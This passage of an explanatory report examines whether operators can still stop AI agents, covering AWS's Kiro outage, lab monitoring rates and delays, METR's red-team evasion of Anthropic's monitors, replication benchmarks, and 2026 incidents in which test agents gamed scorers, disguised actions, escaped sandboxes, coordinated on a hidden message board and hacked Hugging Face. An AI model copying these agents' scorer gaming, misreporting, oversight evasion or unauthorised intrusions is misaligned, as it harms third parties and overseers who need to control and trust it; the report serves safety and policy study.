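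The company's cloud and power suppliers could still step in if they had a reason to, but closing the account or cutting the power would also stop everything else the company runs there. A company that hands administration over to agents may therefore lose the ability to stop one agent without shutting down its other systems.

### What agents do in cloud operations

Kiro, a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025, can change live systems as well as write code. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless someone changes that setting (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). But Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them that engineer's permissions. Once an engineer turned off these requests, Kiro could do whatever the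 engineer could.

Other companies have replaced some prompts with automatic checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) discusses two such checks, Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's auto-review for Codex. In both, an AI system decides which of a coding agent's actions are too risky to allow. Users can change which kinds of action the check blocks and add exceptions. OpenAI warns that its check "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

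Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours asserts in *Landmark new METR report* (2026) that most people who use agents in technology companies let them act without asking for approval and with all of the user's permissions, but he gives no figures. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time without human intervention, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Even short stretches aren't necessarily safe, because an agent can delete a database in seconds.

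Agents also respond to incidents. According to the blog Gaugr, which summarises an Anthropic report, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a brief description of the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude examined the running jobs, tested settings one at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option. The engineer had good reason to grant broad access, since every hour of delay wasted expensive computing time. Emergencies put people under pressure to give agents powerful permissions and leave little time to consider whether they should.

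### The December 2025 disruption at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use to manage their cloud costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays their account and reports a second incident involving another agent, Amazon Q Developer.

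Amazon denies that AI was to blame. A spokesperson told Reuters that the December event was brief and resulted from user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In both cases, the engineers made changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

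The December interruption affected a single service in mainland China, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*. It was far less severe than an AWS outage two months earlier that took many companies' websites offline. No one has reported that Kiro resisted correction, so this was not a loss of control.

The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether to blame the agent for choosing to delete the environment or the company for letting it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming permissions, but it is probably right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. That is not very reassuring, because access controls are an operator's main way of restraining an agent, and one of the world's largest cloud companies had set them wrongly. Amazon says it has since added "numerous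 safeguards" (TechRadar, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*), which Particle.news identifies as mandatory reviews and training.

### Agents inside AI laboratories

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. The company found no area in which Claude worked without any human involvement. Anthropic made these estimates itself, from internal messages and documents.

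An automatic monitor screens every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August it assessed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*.

People could not have done this screening. Spending ten seconds on each of a billion decisions would have taken about 2.8 million hours, or a month's full-time work for more than 17,000 people. Anthropic therefore uses AI systems to guard against its own agents, and people see only what those systems pass on. A second monitor reads transcripts afterward and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, which sends about 50 of them to people.

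Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, estimate that people read at most one in a million of the transcripts that Anthropic monitors. They infer a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week from the monitor's rate of flagging one or two in every thousand. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions reached a person. The monitors select the cases that look most serious, so these proportions are less alarming than they would be if reviewers picked transcripts at random. The protection that reviewers give depends mainly on how often the monitors miss a serious case.

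The monitors miss some activity. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used platform, and OpenAI says only that it monitors most of its deployments. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Whatever the agents' reasons, this shows the problem with giving an agent the administrator's role, because these agents could turn off the monitoring they were meant to be under.

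Even a correct alert takes time to have an effect. In an incident in September 2026, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Redwood Research estimates that an agent could take thousands of unsupervised actions in just one hour. At Anthropic, people almost always review a case within a week, which is soon enough to discover a plan that unfolds slowly but too late to interrupt a quick one.

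A large incident could make the wait much longer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to review at 50 a week. They acknowledge that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, and Anthropic could presumably stop a whole group of agents without reading every transcript. But staff would then have to decide to halt a lot of useful work before they understood what was wrong.

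### Could an internal agent start a rogue deployment?

METR investigated this question in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used them. METR judged it plausible that agents at all four companies had the means and a motive to start a very small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

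METR judged the agents' abilities from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used the agents. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were weak at stealth and strategic judgement. One METR researcher drew up 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and 80,000 Hours reports that the company's best internal models scored close to chance at telling them apart. 80,000 Hours also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in four runs.

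The evidence of motive is that agents often broke rules to finish hard tasks. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but the account it had access to had run out of credit. It searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead. The agent had replaced a lost supplier on a very small scale, to complete its assignment rather than to survive. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

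To test what a hostile Claude could do, METR placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to play the part of one. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to 80,000 Hours, he found that an agent using an employee's normal permissions could start an unmonitored job with enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. He expected that a misaligned Claude would be caught within days, or weeks at most, if it tried to do anything meaningful. Anthropic fixed weaknesses as he found them.

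80,000 Hours' account matches METR's main conclusions but is bolder on two points. It describes models as able to start deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals", whereas METR says only that they plausibly had a motive, and most of METR's evidence concerns agents that cheated on tasks people had given them. 80,000 Hours also puts more emphasis on how easily Rein got past the monitors. METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. Advanced models work through hard problems in writing that monitors can read, so METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do what Rein did.

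The judgement about shutdown assumes that someone has started an active investigation, or that the company is willing to prioritize stopping the agents over other work. It covers only deployments of significant scale, and a small one might go unnoticed for longer. The hands-on test took place only at Anthropic, so conclusions about monitoring at the other three companies rest more on what those companies told METR.

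METR's assessment is the best available evidence for the moderate version of the argument from dependence. Agents could get some computing power without permission, but the company still owned the machines and could find and stop anything large. This may not last, because the agents were held back mostly by their own poor judgement. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and laboratories have since released stronger models.

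### Keeping the final switch in human hands

Operators can give an agent some administrative jobs and withhold others. They can divide duties so that no agent can both make a dangerous change and approve it, keep records that the agent cannot edit, and set hardware limits that software cannot override. An agent might then administer thousands of machines while a person keeps the power to stop it.

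Anthropic and OpenAI already require two users to approve access to model weights, according to 80,000 Hours. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. A two-person rule makes it harder for an agent to copy the weights to an outside machine. It is less useful against an internal rogue deployment, which METR thought possible at both Anthropic and OpenAI. AWS also required a second person's approval, but its engineers could make changes without it.

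Several independent records are harder to evade than a single monitor. 80,000 Hours points out that an agent hiding inside a company would have to deal with cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, which would all have to agree if anyone investigated. This works best if there is at least one record the agent cannot edit. A laboratory that owns its data centres has to create an outside record of this kind, since it doesn't get the bills that a company renting its machines would receive.

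Dividing duties between two AI systems is a weaker safeguard, because they may share the same blind spots. AI companies mostly monitor their models with their own models. They can check for collusion by showing a monitor invented examples of misbehaviour and seeing whether it reports them, but 80,000 Hours says the companies are not yet doing this at scale.

A hardware limit could be a switch that cuts the power or network connection and that no program can override. Another is the cap on outgoing data that Redwood Research suggests for catching stolen weights. Both work even if the agent controls all the software. But the cap does not stop an agent that stays on the systems it already runs on, and the switch helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. Pistillo and colleagues' review of what laboratories disclose covers monitors and approvals but mentions no such switch.

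All human checks slow the work down. At Anthropic, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. They use Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, to explain why this creates pressure to remove people:

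overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of time one step takes, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. If people responded twice as fast, sessions would finish 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4)). If nobody had to respond, they would finish five times as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller. Some sessions are idle only because their users have gone home, and much of the waiting is for new instructions rather than approval.

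Having people approve only the most important decisions would take far less time than having them approve everything. If one in 100,000 of the billion decisions in August had needed a person's approval, and each approval had taken ten minutes, the work would have taken about 1,700 hours, or a month's work for roughly ten full-time staff. Those decisions could include turning off a monitor, deleting a live system or issuing a key that never expires. The difficulty is making sure that an agent can't pass off a dangerous action as a routine one.

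Laboratories still leave their most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, to senior staff. It isn't clear which decisions they will reserve for people as agents improve. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it was considering a requirement that people approve certain decisions, but it has not specified which ones.

A person's approval is also a weak safeguard if they accept whatever the agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. They don't report how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the figure doesn't measure the agent's influence, but it is high enough to cast doubt on approval as a safeguard. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing reviewers by planting flawed proposals among the real ones, much as US airport security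 projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. No laboratory has published such a test of the people who review its monitors' alerts.

Companies could respond to slow reviews by letting AI systems stop agents, for example by ending their jobs or revoking their access to a model. This might have saved OpenAI two and a half hours in the September incident. It would be useful alongside a switch held by people, but if it replaced that switch, stopping an agent would depend on another AI system deciding to do so.

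## What replication tests and the incidents of 2026 show

An agent inside a company's systems depends on that company until a copy of it runs somewhere else. Researchers have tested whether models can make such copies when told to. The incidents of 2026 show how agents behaved when they got past their limits without being asked to.

### The four parts of replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published its main replication tests in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* tested seven leading models on 20 kinds of task, covering four things an agent would have to do to spread across the internet.

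| Part | Example task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, or pass a simple identity check | Good at renting machines and handling cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check completely |
| Deploying onto computers | Start working copies on a network of machines, each able to do the same | Struggled |
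| Persisting | Set up a system for controlling many machines | Struggled |

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but on only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions. These scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% chance of success on each one to score 50% (1 − 0.933¹⁰). Nine failed attempts don't lower the score if the tenth succeeds, but outside a test, any failure could lead to the agent being detected.

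AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 kinds of task. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at deploying copies and keeping them running. These weaknesses matter most for operational independence, because an agent that can rent a machine but can't keep running on it will soon need its operator again.

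AISI tested each part separately, but a real agent would have to complete them all in sequence. With a 60% chance at each of the four parts, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would also have to avoid detection. The tests used simplified tasks and, where possible, simulated services. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

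Low scores are more informative, because a model that can't do the individual parts of a task probably can't do the whole task. But some models scored badly because they refused a task, skipped steps that seemed unethical or claimed to have finished work they had not started. AISI expected newer image generators to make the identity check much easier to pass. Its published figures end in the third quarter of 2025, before the release of the models behind most of the incidents below.

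### Tests in which the agent already had access

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems had made working copies of themselves. Each system had ten attempts. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded once, and one with 123 billion succeeded seven times.

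In the Fudan tests, self-replication means creating a separate, running copy on a device that the system can already access. The agent had to log in, transfer its weights, install missing software and start the copy. It did not have to get its weights past a developer's security, find a machine, pay for it or keep it once the owner noticed. The tests therefore mostly cover deployment, which is one of AISI's four parts of self-replication. They are good evidence that a small open-weight model can install itself on a machine that someone has made available, but they provide little evidence about whether it could get that machine.

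Pan and colleagues mainly used open-weight models, because a copy of a closed model's agent would still depend on the developer's servers.

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested agents in an environment where they could already start programs. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told each agent to keep its own service available on a cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one. An automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the lasting solution was to set up a separate copy that this process would not shut down.

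Fourteen of the 21 model versions never managed this. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed it in 70% of runs. Qwen-2.5-72B started extra copies in 80% of runs but always put them where the process would remove them. The agents were arguably following instructions, since their task was to keep the service running. Every copy also stayed on the cluster, so the cluster's owner could have switched it off.

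The research group Palisade removed part of this head start in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told models to break into deliberately vulnerable, undefended test servers and start a copy of an open-weight model there. Excluding refusals, open-weight models succeeded in 0% to 33% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 33% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%. GPT-5.4 and Claude were copying another model's weights, not their own. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding poorly secured servers with suitable processors.

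### How safety frameworks treat replication

While test scores rose, Anthropic and OpenAI gave replication less weight in their frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter protections, known as ASL-3. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those protections, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

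Pan and colleagues report that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once counted self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. The framework's second version moved replication from the tracked risks to a research category, so replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

Both companies can still test for replication, and replication is not harmful in itself. But neither would still have to act on a high score, so outsiders have less reason to assume that a dangerous result would delay a release.

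### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed a series of smaller incidents. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. The following week, other agents began leaving notes for one another on that server, using a shared login that OpenAI had given them. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

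OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, a day after agents in a security test had taken control of the package server. Responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the server, responders found that someone had administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed security tests on 7 July.

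The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice the agents' message board for weeks. One team saw the notes in May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its importance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

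### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, through a different flaw in the package server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI's tests had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them joined a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

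Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the test's automated scorer. Early coverage in Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, but in both accounts they were trying to pass a test.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers by exploiting flaws in the company's systems and using login details that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran their own programs there and on a machine rented by a cloud company's customer. The models issuing the commands stayed on OpenAI's hardware.

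Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says it had detected and responded to an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system earlier that week. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

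Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged other agents breaking into the company's own systems. While investigating them, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder had taken the same credentials. It took OpenAI 12 days from the agents' first internet access to connect them to the attack.

OpenAI's shutdown came about a week too late to affect the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the activity fell sharply on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had produced little that would help them fool the scorer. The agents that had coordinated the attack were among those that stopped. Hugging Face's response also helped contain the damage.

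The shutdown also took time. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work using the main model's family and locked down the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running. The company had overlooked this version even with staff from across the company working on the response, and there is no suggestion that the model had hidden it. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 in less than five hours, but it knew which service to close.

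Ending an agent's run did not remove everything it had made, and what remains can help another agent get past its limits. The agents that triggered the alert on 19 July used a different model from those that attacked Hugging Face. They found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

The evidence on the attack is unusually good, but most of the evidence on OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for a review of only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the whole shutdown and most of the earlier warnings. Hugging Face's disclosure does independently confirm that Hugging Face noticed the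 attack before OpenAI recognised its own part in it.

### Four questions about each incident

How far an agent escaped its operator's control depends on whose computers ran the model, whose accounts the agent used, who noticed what it was doing, and what stopped it.

ROME, the model from an Alibaba-affiliated laboratory that tried to mine cryptocurrency during training, never left its developers' machines. The developers report in their paper that a cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder and identified the agent only after comparing the alerts with records of its actions.

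| Incident | Whose computers ran the model | Whose accounts it used | Who noticed, and when | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | The laboratory's | The laboratory's | A firewall, after alerts in several runs | The developers tightened its restrictions |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, from 26 June | OpenAI's | A shared login from OpenAI | OpenAI, after a day | A crash on 4 July, then OpenAI |
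| Hugging Face attack, 8–13 July | OpenAI's | Exposed accounts of Hugging Face users and others | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI after 12 days | The end of many test runs, and Hugging Face's response |
| Second takeover at OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI's | Keys left by earlier agents | OpenAI, the same day | OpenAI ended the tests |

Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Because all three models were its own and closed, Anthropic could cut off their access to computing power once it knew what they were doing. In August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations.

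Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports another incident at OpenAI in the autumn, in which a model got out of a training environment that was meant to have no internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI discovered this afterwards and paused training of its most advanced models. It has since resumed training them without internet access. The incident appears to be the one in September in which OpenAI was slow to stop a run that its monitor had flagged. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites during the summer.

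*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026), published in November, describes another OpenAI research model that tried to reach the internet after its approved connection failed. The model wrote its own network software and probed cloud services for a way out.

These agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems while still running on their operators' computers, but by December 2026 there was no confirmed public case of a full escape, as Sourbut uses the term. OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face on any day by ending the tests, but for 12 days it did not know that it needed to.

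Better monitoring could shorten that delay. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. But monitors can be wrong if agents falsify the records the monitors read. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they often said so openly in their written reasoning.

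### Why the lack of an escape is weak evidence

Few agents seem to have tried to escape, which is less reassuring than many failed attempts would be. AISI said in December 2025 that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little reason to copy themselves to another server, because they wanted a passing score and a copy would not have earned them one. Some risked or ended their own runs to give other agents information about the scorer, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive, at least in those circumstances. But this doesn't show that they would have failed if they had tried to escape, since they had internet access, other people's credentials and, by 13 July, administrator access to OpenAI's package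 server.

The number of serious attempts limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of successes. If n agents make independent attempts and all fail, the highest success rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, a hundred with 3%, and a thousand with 0.3%. With no attempts, the formula gives no limit. Millions of agents that write code all day and never try to leave don't count towards n, though they suggest such attempts are rare.

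Such cases may not stay rare, because models behave differently when their circumstances change. Air and colleagues cite an experiment that trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights, or what it took to be its weights, in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. Pan and colleagues report that some systems copied themselves without instructions after learning, during an unrelated task, that people intended to shut them down. Both experiments were artificial, and neither involved an agent that had to survive outside the laboratory.

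Newer models may also be more likely to exceed their instructions. In fully simulated tests that AISI reported in September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running without its cyber safeguards, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Because the tests were simulated, they show that the models sometimes break rules, but not that they can get away from an operator who is trying to stop them.

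The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask, after every serious incident, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. To answer that, they would need access to the models as well as the logs, because the logs record only what the agents did.

An escape could also have happened without anyone confirming it. The public learned of the July attack because Hugging Face detected it and published a report before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A smaller company might have missed the intrusion, and an agent running unnoticed on a badly monitored server would have no victim to report it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

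## What people could still withhold from an escaped agent

Once an agent has fully escaped to outside hardware, closing the operator's account would achieve nothing, so other people would have to withhold something the agent needed. The narrowest measures do little harm to anyone else, but they work only if somebody can identify the agent's accounts or machines. Measures that don't require that knowledge are broader, and the broadest hurt everyone.

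| What people withhold | Who has to act | What they need to know | Who else loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and rentals | Each host, model provider or payment company | Which customer is the agent | Almost nobody |
| Servers | Police and courts in each country | Which machines the agent is using | Other customers on those machines |
| Electricity | The owner of the building, or the utility | Which building the machines are in | Everyone whose systems run there |
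| Internet connections | Network companies in many countries | That the agent is spreading online | Nearly everyone |
| Labour | Millions of workers | Nothing about where the agent is | Everyone |

### Accounts, servers and emergency orders

Closing an account or seizing a server can stop an agent that runs in only one place. An agent with many copies is harder to stop, because any copy that investigators miss could start more. If they had a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they would find all of them 35% of the time with ten copies (0.9¹⁰), but only 0.5% of the time with fifty (0.9⁵⁰). Records on one machine might lead them to others, which would improve their chances.

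In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Her objection applies best to small models, because an agent that needs eight data-centre processors could run undetected in far fewer places.

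In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), the bill would require companies that develop powerful AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and a company that violated an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

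Such an order would bind the developer, but after a full escape it could shut down only its own copies of the model, not the one that got away, however large the fine. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to solve cyber intrusions immediately. In early October, ITPro expected that it could be months before any of the American shutdown bills became law.

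A British proposal would do more against an escaped agent, because it also covers the companies that might be hosting one. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment, backed by 11 MPs, that would let a minister shut down data centres. Operators would have to install equipment for this and hold regular drills, but could challenge an order in the High Court. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Such a law would cover only machines in Britain.

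### Cutting the electricity

If a host could not or would not stop an agent, the authorities might try to cut the power to its hardware. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop" and conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it quickly. They think a power cut would be most wanted when a moderately dangerous system was running on hardware that officials had already identified. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court.

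Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which a shutdown order could fail. For example, officials might not be able to find the machines. Data centres also have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Generators eventually run out of fuel, but an agent could use the extra hours to copy itself elsewhere. It is also legally uncertain who can order what. Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

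Nobody had to cut the power to withdraw Fable 5, because Anthropic obeyed the government's order.

Some people who want to govern AI through the electricity system would make large data centres meet conditions before connecting to the grid. Owners might have to disclose what kinds of AI they would run, and show that they could stop them without cutting off hospitals or banks that used the same data centre. The rules could also stop owners from using backup generators to defeat an emergency order. Quebec's electricity company already has a similar power over cryptocurrency miners, though its purpose is to protect the grid. It can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

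Supporters of these ideas accept that they have limits. Electricity is easier to obtain than advanced chips, and a data centre can generate its own or move to another country. Small users would also escape notice. Quebec's rules apply to cryptocurrency miners with at least 50 kilowatts of capacity, which is enough for about 83 gaming cards at 600 watts each. An agent running on one card would draw less power than a kettle. Controls on electricity could therefore limit an agent's growth but would do little to stop a small one from surviving.

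### Three extreme responses

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the US government could do if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe. He looks only at measures that could work globally and that the United States could take alone at short notice, so he leaves out cutting power to particular data centres.

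The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse, which would produce sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At peak strength, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse's field tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are especially well shielded.

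A strong electromagnetic pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions (15 million ÷ 100,000). The damage to power grids could be enormous, and might hurt people's ability to fight the AI system more than it hurt the system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the conditions for success could all hold at once.

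Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop copies of the system from spreading and working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing:** The largest networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. The US government would need control over most of these networks at once, including many based abroad.
- **Website names:** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. If all 13 servers went offline, stored records would keep many names working for about a day. A capable AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.
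- **Physical connections:** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

Any of these would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies, and none would delete any copies of the AI system. An agent that reached its model over the internet would stop, but one with the weights on its own machine could keep running, and people would have to search for it without the internet.

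The last option is to release specialised AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. Another would hunt down the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative and people might lose control of them too. Restrictions meant to keep the second kind under human control could leave it too weak to defeat the rogue system, although it would have the advantage of using whole data centres while the rogue system would have to take whatever machines it could get.

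Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a system that has already spread worldwide. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis, and argues that prevention is essential because there is no good response.

His pessimism does not apply to every escaped agent, because he assumes a system that threatens humanity and may be able to survive without human maintainers. An agent renting a few servers is far less capable and dangerous. Where the authorities can identify specific targets, he expects more limited measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, to work better and do less damage. People's options therefore get much worse once they no longer know where the agent is running.

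### Who is behind the attack?

RAND also ran an exercise on how officials might choose between such measures (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played senior US officials advising the president. The researchers ran the same two-hour scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts.

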